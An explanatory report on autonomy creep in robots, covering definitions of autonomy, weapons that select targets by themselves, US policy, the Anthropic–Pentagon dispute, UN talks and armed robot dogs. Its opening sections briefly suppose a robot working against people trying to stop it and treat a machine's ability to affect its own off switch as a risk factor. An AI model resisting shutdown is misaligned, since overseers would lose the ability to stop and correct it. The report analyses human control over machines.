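# Autonomy creep from weapons to household and workplace robots: when a machine's independence becomes a risk

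## What does it mean for a robot to be independent?

An autonomous robot is a machine that carries out a task in the physical world without a person directing each step. Naval guns that shoot down missiles and robot vacuum cleaners both fit this definition, and engineers keep letting such machines make more decisions alone. *Autonomy creep* is the gradual passing of decisions from people to machines, within one use or from one use to another, without anyone deciding on the whole change. The term has no settled definition in the literature, and it covers three dangers that are easy to confuse. A robot may hurt someone while doing what its owner told it to do, a person may use a robot to do harm, or a robot may work against the people who are trying to stop it. The third danger requires much more of the machine than the other two.

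*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, defines autonomy as a machine's ability to execute a task without human input, through the interaction of its programming with the environment. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) gives much the same definition. This definition is broad enough to include a toaster. To examine what happens when machines take over decisions from people, it is better to treat autonomy as the range of decisions that a machine makes and carries out without a person approving each one. A toaster then has some autonomy, but only over when to pop up the toast.

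### Automatic, automated, autonomous

One common scheme sorts machines by how sophisticated their control is. An *automatic* machine gives a simple, fixed response to what happens around it. Scharre and Horowitz's examples are the toaster and the trip wire, and Boulanin and Verbruggen add the factory arm, which follows a set procedure and cannot adjust to unexpected events. An *automated* machine, such as a programmable thermostat, follows more complex rules. Some writers reserve *autonomous* for machines whose behaviour nobody could predict directly from the code, such as a robot that has taught itself to walk.

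Experts disagree about where to draw the lines between "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous". Some regard an autonomous system as just a more complex automated one, while others hold that it must understand what its user intends and choose among courses of action. The categories also give odd results as a guide to danger. In Scharre and Horowitz's examples, a thermostat that learns its owner's habits ranks as more autonomous than a self-driving car. The three terms reflect whether someone who knows the rules can predict what the machine will do.

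All these machines run through the same cycle, which Boulanin and Verbruggen call sense, decide and act (roboticists often say "plan" instead of "decide"). Sensors collect data, and software interprets them, usually by looking for patterns. A control system then selects an action, and motors or other devices carry it out. The software interprets data by mathematical methods that differ from human sight, so it also makes different errors from people. In one experiment that Boulanin and Verbruggen cite, a vision program labeled a lion as a library after a change to the photograph that was too slight for the eye to notice.

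Machines differ most in the middle step. A landmine follows a single rule, which is to detonate if the weight on it lies between two values. A robot vacuum cleaner may also use a model of its world, such as a map of the floor, to keep track of places its sensors cannot currently see, but it still goes from situation to action by fixed rules. Boulanin and Verbruggen call both of these *reactive* control. In *deliberative* control, the designer supplies a goal or a way of scoring outcomes, and the system works out which actions to take to achieve the goal or score well. Because no person wrote down those steps, the question of a robot resisting its own shutdown arises for deliberative machines but not for landmines.

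### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Another way to measure autonomy is by the person's role, regardless of how clever the machine is. With a *human in the loop*, the machine stops and waits for a person before continuing. With a *human on the loop*, it proceeds by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the *human out of the loop*, nobody can intervene. Some systems move between these arrangements depending on the mission and the rules in force.

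The classic example of a finer scale has ten levels and comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). At the lowest level, the person makes all the decisions. At the fifth, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the sixth, it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. At the tenth, the computer decides whether to act at all and whether to tell anyone afterwards. Moving from level five to level six means that the machine will act even when its operator isn't paying attention.

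In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, criticized such ladders, concluding that defining levels of autonomy was a waste of time and money. Scharre and Horowitz illustrate the problem with a mine and a toaster. Both work without a human in the loop and use simple mechanical switches, so they rank the same on control and complexity, but the mine is riskier because of the task it performs. Scharre and Horowitz therefore recommend asking which functions a machine performs alone instead of calling the whole machine autonomous, and Boulanin and Verbruggen follow the same approach. For example, a missile that finds its own target raises more hard questions than one that only finds its own way.

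Definitions of an *autonomous weapon system* differ in how much they require of the machine. A US Department of Defense directive of November 2012, reported at the time by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), defined it as a weapon that, once a person has switched it on, can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross also bases its definition on whether the weapon selects and attacks targets. The United Kingdom's 2017 doctrine required much more of the system, which had to understand "higher-level" intent and direction. The American definition, taken literally, covers guns already in use at sea, while the British one may cover no existing weapon. Scharre and Horowitz object to any definition that includes large numbers of existing weapons, because the public worry concerns future ones. But the American definition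 is better for studying how decisions pass from people to machines, because it depends on who picks the target. A definition that requires an intelligent machine would apply too late to track that change.

### Four dimensions of independence

Risk therefore depends more on a machine's combination of features than on its overall level of independence. Four features matter most: how wide its task is, how long it runs unwatched, how much force it may use, and whether it can affect its own off switch. Scharre and Horowitz do not include the off switch among their dimensions, and there would be little reason to list it for a mine or a thermostat. It becomes important once a machine has hands, or software between the button and the motors.

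Four machines show that a robot can have some features of independence without the others. The first is an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner. The second is a ship's automatic anti-missile gun such as the Phalanx, which uses radar to find and track incoming missiles. The third is a humanoid (a robot of roughly human shape) under *teleoperation*, meaning a person steers it from a distance. The fourth is a home robot with arms, run by a *vision-language-action model*, a large AI model that turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements.

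| Machine | Width of task | Time unwatched | Force | Effect on its own off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Cleaning floors | Hours, often in an empty house | A bump against a chair leg | May drive itself back to its charger, but cannot stop anyone from lifting it |
| Anti-missile gun | Shooting down incoming threats | Seconds of firing, with a crew on watch | Lethal | None: the crew sets the mode from a console that the gun cannot reach |
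| Teleoperated humanoid | Whatever the operator can do through it | Almost none | Strong arms and a heavy body | Its hands could reach a switch, if the operator sent them there |
| Home robot with a vision-language-action model | As wide as the requests people make | Potentially hours | Strong arms, near people | Its hands could reach a switch or a plug, and the model selects the movements |

Ranked by human control alone, the vacuum cleaner would be the most independent machine here, because only it regularly works with nobody in the building. It is also the least dangerous. The gun can kill, and the person on the loop has less control over it than that phrase suggests. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, militaries intend defensive weapons of this sort to fire by themselves only where the engagement is too short for a human to respond. The crew can therefore take the gun out of automatic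 mode before or after an engagement, but has little chance of correcting it during one. The gun's task keeps its independence narrow, since it engages only things that fly at the ship and stays bolted to the deck.

The two remaining machines may differ only in what controls them. If a model replaces a humanoid's operator, the robot moves from the third row of the table to the fourth with no change to its motors or hands. This is a practical prospect because developers train such models on recordings of robots at work. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, a Reuters story, reports that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 did no productive work and went to research institutions or to companies that wanted data for improving AI models. An operator who steers a robot through a chore may therefore be supplying the examples from which a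 model learns to do it without an operator.

### From a spoken request to a movement

Conventional industrial robots offer a contrast. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body that counts the world's robots, uses the international standard definition of an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes" (IFR, 2026). Typically, an engineer specifies a series of positions, and the arm moves through them in the same order on every cycle. If a car door is missing from its fixture, an arm without a sensor to detect this will go through the welding motions anyway. The arrangement is safe largely because a fence keeps people away from the arm, so it does not need to recognise them.

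A home has no safety fence around the robot, objects don't stay in fixed positions, and an instruction like "bring me the blue cup" contains almost none of the detail the robot's motors need. A vision-language-action model turns such instructions, together with camera images, into movements. It is adapted from a *foundation model*, a large AI model trained on broad data and then put to many uses. Developers usually start with a network that has already learned from large amounts of text and images which words go with which things. They then train it on recordings of robots performing tasks, which pair the camera images and the instruction with the robot's movements.

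Software first turns the spoken request into text. The model receives the text and the current camera picture, both converted into numbers. It then computes the next small piece of motion, much as a chatbot computes the next fragment of a sentence. This might be moving the hand two centimetres forward, turning the wrist a little and keeping the gripper open. Lower-level controllers drive the motors to carry out the motion. The cameras then supply a new picture and the model computes again, repeating the cycle until the cup is in the person's hand or something goes wrong. Some designs use one model to break the request into steps (find the cup, grasp it, carry it) and a faster one to produce the movements for each step.

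No line of the program contains a rule for blue cups. The robot may therefore handle a cup, or a phrasing, that never appeared in its training, but an engineer cannot tell from the code what it will do with the next one. That unpredictability makes it autonomous in the strict sense that Scharre and Horowitz describe. *Five IFR Trends*, from All About Industries, describes the IFR's forecast that the industry will shift from purely rule-based logic to robots that learn tasks for themselves, partly in simulation, and take instructions in natural language. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) still classes the humanoids that would tidy a house as prototypes, and quotes Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, who expects robots in daily life in five to ten years.

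### How many there are

Most machines in use today are of the older sort. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, released on 24 September 2026, first reported the current stock of industrial robots, which was 5 million in 2025, up 9% on the year, with more than 600,000 newly installed. Rachman and colleagues also write "around 5 million", but their link leads to IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report*, which gives the 2024 count of 4,664,000. They add that most deployed robots are single-purpose industrial units, which is true only if household robots are excluded. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* reports sales of almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025 alone, nearly seven times the entire factory stock. IFR bases its service-robot figures on a sample of 238 suppliers and does not scale them up to the whole industry.

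Rachman and colleagues give figures of about 2,500 humanoid robots shipped in 2024 and about 82,000 projected for 2026. They link the projection to a press release by the Yano Research Institute, a market research firm, but give no separate source for the 2024 figure. That figure is roughly consistent with Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited*, which gives production of fewer than 2,000 in 2024 and more than 20,000 in 2025. IFR found about 7,000 sales in 2025, but it counted only full-size machines above 140 centimetres and left out consumer and military models.

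Yano's 82,000 looks too high. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* counted just over 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year, and Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) puts Counterpoint's nine-month total at just over 38,000. Unless Yano counts machines that Counterpoint leaves out, reaching 82,000 would require about 44,000 shipments in the last quarter, more than in the first three combined. TrendForce's *Diverging Humanoid Robot Strategies* (2025) has a more plausible forecast of more than 50,000 for the year.

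Forecasts have also been too low. According to I-Connect007, Berg Insight expected manufacturers to ship 16,000 humanoid robots in 2026. They shipped more than that in the third quarter. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) forecast shipments of 38,000 in 2030.

However, a humanoid can be shipped without being independent. Entertainment, performance, data production and research made up more than 60% of Counterpoint's total for the first half of 2026, while manufacturing made up 13% and warehousing and logistics 5%. Interact Analysis found that real-world use grew by 10% in 2025 while production grew tenfold. IFR also applies the word "autonomously" loosely in its official count. Its criteria, as reported by The Straits Times, require a humanoid to operate autonomously in an environment designed for humans, but IFR notes that most current applications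 are specialised and often require a remote human operator.

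## How much do weapons already decide for themselves?

Most humanoid robots still need an operator, but some weapons have worked without one for decades. Warships carry guns that fire at incoming missiles without a sailor approving the shot, and by the early 1990s an Israeli drone could hunt for enemy radars by itself. People still make decisions about these weapons, but earlier and with less knowledge of what the weapon will hit. The argument over autonomous weapons is largely about how early people can make the last decision and still be in control, and the rules in force in late 2026 don't settle it.

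### Guns that fire before a crew can react

A missile flying at the speed of sound covers ten kilometres in about thirty seconds. In that time a ship's crew would have to notice it, make sure it was not a friendly aircraft, approve the shot and leave the gun enough time to hit it. If six missiles arrived together, the crew would have to do this six times. Navies dealt with this by having people make the decision before the attack. Engineers and officers settle in advance what kind of radar track counts as a threat, and the crew decides when to put the gun into automatic mode.

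*Armed robots are on the horizon*, a July 2026 Washington Post story published in The Spokesman-Review, points out that the American military already relies on such weapons, including the ship-based cannons known as the Close-In Weapon System. The crew's decision to put the gun in automatic mode remains a good guide to what it will shoot, because very few things other than missiles fly straight at a warship so fast. Whether the crew can predict what the gun will shoot is a better test of control than whether somebody pressed a button. A sailor with two seconds to approve a shot would have little basis for refusing, whereas the officer who chose automatic mode had time to ask whether there were airliners nearby.

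### Weapons that search for a target

A *loitering munition* is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then destroys itself in the attack. Unlike a ship's gun, which fires at threats that approach it, a loitering munition searches for its target, so the person who launches it may not know which object it will hit, or where, or when.

Since the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy has been able to detect, attack and destroy radar transmitters by itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, argues that this made it an autonomous weapon under the definition the Pentagon adopted about twenty years later. A person decides when to launch the Harpy and where to send it, accepting that it will attack radars, but the weapon selects which radar to attack. Its smaller successor, the Mini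 Harpy, can stay in the air for 120 minutes and has a range of 100 kilometres, according to *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019), a report on the arms industry for the Dutch peace organisation PAX. A commander's judgment about what is in the search area may therefore be two hours old when the weapon strikes.

Some newer munitions can do more than the Harpy, yet leave more of the decision to a person. Operators largely piloted earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 and chose the target. They gave up control only for the final dive, when the guidance system could keep following the target even if the data link failed. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that when an Altius finds a possible target, the operator must decide whether to engage or abort. Just Security concludes that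 a weapon's autonomy depends partly on how it is engineered and partly on whether people choose to let it act.

This makes autonomy creep hard to see from outside. If an Altius already contains the software for the whole attack, an army could remove the operator's approval by changing a setting or a standing order, without buying anything new. There is already a dispute about how autonomously the Turkish Kargu-2 drone has been used. Its maker, STM, says that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya to find and attack supply convoys and retreating fighters with no data connection between operator and drone. Some analysts inferred that the drones had been fully autonomous. STM disputes this, and people in the convoys could not tell from a strike whether an operator or software had selected the target.

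### Finishing the attack after the radio link fails

In Ukraine, the pressure to take decisions away from operators comes mainly from jamming. Almost every drone needs a continuous radio link to a person, and it may crash or drift off course if electronic warfare, hills or distance break that link. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 analysis from a Washington research institute, estimates that a typical strike with one small attack drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. Drones now fly roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters story, attributes about 70% of Russian casualties to them. An army whose drones depended less on the link would lose fewer of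 them and could assign fewer people to each.

The usual remedy is to automate the last part of the flight. The pilot steers towards the target and selects it on a screen. Software then tracks the target through the camera and steers towards it, even if jamming cuts the signal. Ukraine used a more elaborate version in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups by hand, but each drone could correct its path after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets through its camera, and detonate on impact.

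In these cases, the pilot still decides what to attack but can no longer call the attack off, even if a bus pulls up beside the target at the last moment. Jamming also exposes a weakness in the idea of a human on the loop, a person who watches the weapon and can intervene. The video feed and the command to intervene both depend on the radio link, so once jamming begins, the person can neither watch nor intervene.

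It is less certain whether any army has gone further and fielded a drone that does everything alone. CSIS writes that nobody has, although automatic target recognition and help with navigation are routine in Ukraine, and that Russia has come closest with a drone called the V2U. But later in the same analysis, it describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. Just Security reports that Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025 and that the drone can reportedly find, select and attack a target with no operator involved, but the description of the weapon as autonomous came from Ukrainian intelligence. It is reasonable to believe that the V2U can attack without a link to an operator. Neither source gives figures on how often it selects its own targets in practice, or how often it selects the wrong ones.

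### Does practice change the standard?

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, two scholars of international relations, argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022) that these weapons have changed norms, or standards of what is appropriate, as well as tactics. States make law deliberately, in treaties and formal agreements, but norms can also grow out of *practices*, or patterned ways of doing things, such as how militaries develop, test and use a weapon. If forces repeatedly let a weapon select targets in a certain way, that use sets a precedent and people come to regard it as ordinary, even if nobody proposed the new standard or agreed to it. Such weapons may already be in widespread use by the time diplomats discuss what limits to set.

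Bode and Huelss's main precedent is the armed drone. International law does not prohibit drones themselves, so the legality of each strike depends on how a state uses them. They argue that access to drones appears to have made targeted killing seem acceptable to some states, a significant departure from earlier views. States also justified their strikes with competing readings of legal terms such as "imminence", which bears on when a state may use force in self-defence. Practice and legal argument changed together, but it is harder to show that drones caused the change, since governments that wanted to kill particular people had reasons to stretch the law anyway.

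States sometimes regulate a weapon before using it. Bode and Huelss point out that states regulated submarines, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons only after using them in war, but banned blinding lasers before anyone had a fully operational one. It is already too late to do the same for autonomous weapons, at least those that defend against missiles or attack radars. There may still be time for weapons that search for people.

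Slijper of PAX argues more bluntly that the arms industry is steadily making weapons more autonomous, that loitering munitions in particular risk becoming too autonomous, and that without a new international norm there is a substantial risk of losing human control. PAX asked fifty arms producers how they keep people in control, and rated thirty "high concern", sixteen "medium concern" and only four "best practice". A company working on relevant technology could be rated "high concern" if it had no visible policy and gave no meaningful answer to the survey, so the thirty include firms that were merely secretive.

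A slippery slope also requires that each step make the next one more likely. Loitering munitions fit this pattern only in part. The Harpy selected its own targets in the early 1990s, while the Altius, a far more capable machine, reportedly waits for an operator. The range of things that weapons can recognise has grown more steadily than their independence from operators. The Harpy searched for radars, which are easy to find because they give away their position by transmitting. Cameras and image-recognition software let a weapon look for trucks or tanks, and PAX reported in 2019 that STM was adding facial recognition to the Kargu.

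Slijper also warns of an arms race in which militaries give up control to keep pace with each other. Some official evidence now supports this warning. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, but did not publicly disclose, a revised doctrine on how American forces select targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that a new chapter on the future envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says that a human currently initiates the action, so the change would be a move from in the loop to on the loop. According to the doctrine, the United States may have to adopt completely autonomous systems because of the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the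 loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts can be accurate, since the official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future.

Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on defining autonomy and later served as a defense official in the Biden administration, thinks many objections ignore how modern militaries already fight. He told the Post that American forces would use more advanced autonomous weapons only where commanders had decided to use force and had legal clearance. "The last point of human responsibility changes ...", he said, adding "at least according to Pentagon policy".

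Horowitz is right that the officer who launches a Harpy is answerable for launching it, but an officer can be answerable for an attack without being able to foresee it. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks and hit something unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible, or how a court would assign responsibility. Horowitz's argument works well for the ship's gun, whose targets the crew can predict, but it becomes weaker as the search grows longer and the area more crowded.

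His appeal to weapons already in service also fits what Bode and Huelss describe, because it treats the acceptance of one weapon as a reason to accept the next. He could still be right, and if the older weapons are controllable, it is fair to ask critics which feature of the newer ones makes them worse. The best answer is that the newer weapons search for more kinds of target, over larger areas and for longer.

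### What the American directive requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The U.S. Department of Defense replaced that version with the current *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force. The directive does not require a person to approve every shot, though press reports often say it does. An officer can exercise that judgment when deciding to activate a weapon, provided the level is "appropriate".

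The directive does not define "appropriate". The US Mission to the United Nations said in a 2016 statement, cited by Just Security, that this was deliberate because the right level depends on the situation. A gun defending a ship and a drone searching a town shouldn't need the same supervision. The drawback is that what forces do in practice then determines much of the word's meaning, and Bode and Huelss's argument is strongest on this point.

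In place of a ban, the directive relies on review by senior officials. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon can begin, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. The vice chairman and two under secretaries must approve it again before forces receive it. Several kinds of weapon need no such review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
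- Weapons under an operator's supervision that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against attacks that arrive too fast or in too great a number.
- Weapons under an operator's supervision that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles deployed on operations.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, against equipment.

The defensive exemptions apply only to *materiel* targets, meaning equipment rather than people. The exemptions match the naval guns closely enough to suggest that they were written around weapons already in use.

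The directive contains a safeguard against creep. An approved weapon needs a new review if engineers substantially change its algorithms, mission, environment or set of targets so that it falls outside what the officials approved. Commanders need the same approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption. The safeguard is weaker for semi-autonomous weapons, because their exemption covers any weapon without a mode in which it is "intended" to function autonomously. A drone that could select its own targets can therefore go without the senior review as long as its makers and users intend it to wait for a person.

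Weapons must also stay within the time and area that commanders intended. If they can't, they must end the engagement or get input from the operator before continuing. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These provisions do more than the phrase about human judgment to ensure that someone can stop the machine, although no procedure works if the operator's signal doesn't reach it.

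A separate audit suggests that such principles don't always reach the people who build the systems. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets. The audit concerned a 2021 memo on responsible AI, not the directive. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the memo's principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small, since the Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, and some of those surveyed were at an early stage. The Pentagon office that promotes the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

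### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The directive binds the military but not its suppliers. In early 2026 this led to a dispute over whether a supplier could set its own limits. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, calls unprecedented coercive actions against a prominent American technology firm.

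On weapons, Anthropic argued mainly that Claude was not yet reliable enough to make life-and-death decisions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also warned that AI could one day direct unbeatable swarms of drones or follow every civilian. The administration insisted that the military must be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and branded the company a risk to national security. The administration's broader reasoning appears in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. Under this policy, no company should be able to disable or block an AI system that American forces depend on, because authority over its use belongs to the constitutional chain of command.

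Each side identified a real danger. A supplier that interprets its own restrictions could withdraw a tool during an operation, and its executives are unelected. But if the only limit is that use must be lawful, much of the protection for autonomous weapons comes from a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite by itself.

The government has the advantage so far. The memorandum orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its policy, although agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its alert *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026), interprets this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A US appeals court has upheld the blacklisting of Anthropic, according to a headline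 that accompanied C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) at the start of October.

OpenAI kept working with the military and said it had secured protections against the use of its system in autonomous weapons. Its published principles rule out support for systems that use force without "appropriate levels of human authorization". That wording is close to the directive's, and the principles don't define "appropriate" any more clearly.

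### A revision that has not appeared

The same memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The update must take account of rapidly changing AI capabilities, ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, and fit a policy of adopting AI faster. The memorandum also calls for systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action. It does not tell the Pentagon to keep, drop or define "appropriate levels of human judgment".

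The Pentagon had apparently not published a revision by early December, three months after the deadline. It may have issued one privately, as it did with the targeting doctrine in April. Until it publishes one, the 2023 version is the only public guide to American policy, and nobody outside the government can say what the update changes.

Outside experts have proposed two main changes. Just Security calls on the Pentagon to specify how narrow a "specific target group" must be. Under the existing examples, a particular formation of tanks would qualify, while "any armored vehicle" probably would not. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to also cover the software that coordinates weapons. Its example is Delta, a Ukrainian system that combines reports from drones, satellites and other sensors into a shared picture of the battlefield. If such software selected the target and assigned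 a drone to it, the drone might be quite simple, and a reviewer who examined only the drone would miss how the target was chosen. The CSIS proposal would bring more decisions under review, even though CSIS wants the United States to move faster towards autonomous warfare.

The Pentagon has moved faster on a new command than on the rule. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to supply autonomous and robotic systems to all the armed services. The Pentagon plans for the command to begin operations on 1 October 2027, according to a memo of 30 November described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). It plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, Hegseth is expected to delegate whatever authority he already has,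 according to the memo.

### The Senate's more detailed version

Congress could set limits in law that the Pentagon could not revise alone. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense policy bill, which would write the directive's review process into law and say more about what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means. According to Liang, weapons would have to let human operators supervise them, include a way to intervene or terminate, and have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. They would also have to give controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would maintain a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would ban using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

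These requirements would address some of the problems raised by the weapons in Libya and Ukraine. The argument over the Kargu-2 lacked records of target selection, although a munition that loses its link and blows up may destroy its last records. Supervision and termination are harder to apply to a drone built to carry on after jamming, because nobody can supervise or stop it in its last few seconds. A court or a Pentagon lawyer might decide that a pilot's selection of the target was enough supervision, though a stricter reader might disagree.

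The bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy, and is not meant to halt autonomous weapons. The committee rejected the strictest limits, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed. The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, directs the Pentagon to update its policy to address many of the same issues, but is less specific and leaves more to the department's discretion.

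None of this was law by late November. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* described negotiators still working on a joint House and Senate text, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the whole bill's future uncertain after the Democrats won the elections of 3 November. Delay might not hurt the provisions on autonomy, however. The Senate text largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Reed is in line to chair the committee when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

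### The talks in Geneva

International rules have moved more slowly. Countries have debated autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a legally binding agreement by the end of 2026. The convention's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument. Anews reports that the experts will also recommend what legal form it should take, so a binding protocol remains possible.

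Nearly 100 countries had pushed for a binding treaty to be adopted quickly, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel were among those that opposed binding commitments, and Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled. A US official argued at the UN earlier in the year that human judgment in war is often flawed too and that AI can make force more precise, so a standard that stigmatised the technology could lead to more deaths. This is a serious argument, but it depends on evidence that a given weapon distinguishes targets better than a soldier would, and a treaty could require that evidence.

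The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, pointing out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee resolution the month before. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and to restrict the development and use of the rest. Its proposal doesn't require a person to approve every shot. A ship's anti-missile gun would face restrictions, while a drone that searched for soldiers and attacked them by itself would be illegal.

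The Red Cross and the Pentagon are closer on weapons that attack people than the diplomacy suggests. The American directive also treats these weapons more strictly, since its exemptions for defensive weapons cover only those that target equipment. But senior officials could still approve an autonomous weapon aimed at people under the directive, whereas the Red Cross would ban it. A definition of "unpredictable" will be harder to agree on, because no weapon that searches for its own target is perfectly predictable, and the drafters would have to say how much uncertainty is too much. The convention also works by consensus, so any single country will still be able to block a binding text when the experts finish in 2028.

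## Does autonomy spread from weapons to homes and workplaces?

The rules that governments are debating in Washington and Geneva apply to weapons, but a weapon may share its legs, software and manufacturer with a robot that stacks boxes. Capability spreads readily between the two, for example when engineers who taught one robot to climb stairs reuse the method in another. Lately it has spread more from civilian robots to weapons than the other way. Permission can also spread, if people let a machine act without approval in one place because they are used to it in another. Autonomy creep from weapons to homes would require permission to spread, and there is little evidence of that.

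### Robot dogs with rifles

On 12 November 2026, Salvadoran and Haitian forces took a stadium in Port-au-Prince, Haiti, from the gangs that had held it since 2024. El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, released footage of four-legged robots with guns on their backs walking among the soldiers. Landes reports in *Machine-Gun-Armed Robot Dogs Spotted Patrolling A Stadium in Haiti* that one robot in the footage moves along a narrow passage, but none fires or meets a gang member.

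The robots may be consumer products. NTN24's *Así son los impresionantes perros robot con metralletas acopladas* identifies them as the Unitree Go2, a Chinese model that weighs about 15 kilograms and sells to the public for about $1,600. It says assault rifles are attached to their backs with bolted metal plates. Landes writes that nobody has identified the manufacturer, so the identification is plausible but unconfirmed.

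Accounts also differ on who controls the robots. The Bulgarian report *Въоръжени с автомати кучета роботи се появиха по улиците на Хаити* (2026) describes soldiers operating them remotely to scout dangerous areas, while Landes treats the method of control as undisclosed. Officials have not confirmed whether anyone used the guns, according to Virgilio's *Contro le gangs c'è il cane robot armato di mitra*. Writing about similar machines in Chinese exercises, the Polish technology site Spider's Web notes that a gun on a robot's back doesn't show that its software is allowed to choose a target.

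Armed robot dogs have existed since at least 2021, when the American firms Ghost Robotics and SWORD International unveiled one with a rifle that a trained operator fired remotely. Chinese state television showed another shooting at a training target during exercises with Cambodia in May 2024. The events in Haiti are different because soldiers took the machines on a real operation, and perhaps because the machines came from a shop.

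The Go2's design may also draw on military research. Reuters' *From dance floor to war* reports that Unitree based the designs of its best-selling robot dogs on innovations financed by the US military. If NTN24 has identified the model correctly, American military money helped to produce a Chinese consumer robot that the Salvadoran army then armed. This is good evidence that robot bodies spread from military to civilian use and back, but the ability that spread was walking. Unitree's household customers did not receive a machine that soldiers had trusted to choose targets, and the Salvadoran army may have let the robots decide only where to put their feet.

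### Chinese plans for humanoid soldiers

Military humanoids are at an earlier stage. For its September 2026 study, Reuters reviewed more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, patents, academic papers and other documents. It found that military institutions were testing humanoids against battlefield requirements and trying to acquire robots and the technology to train them. It found no evidence that China had deployed an armed humanoid with an operational unit.

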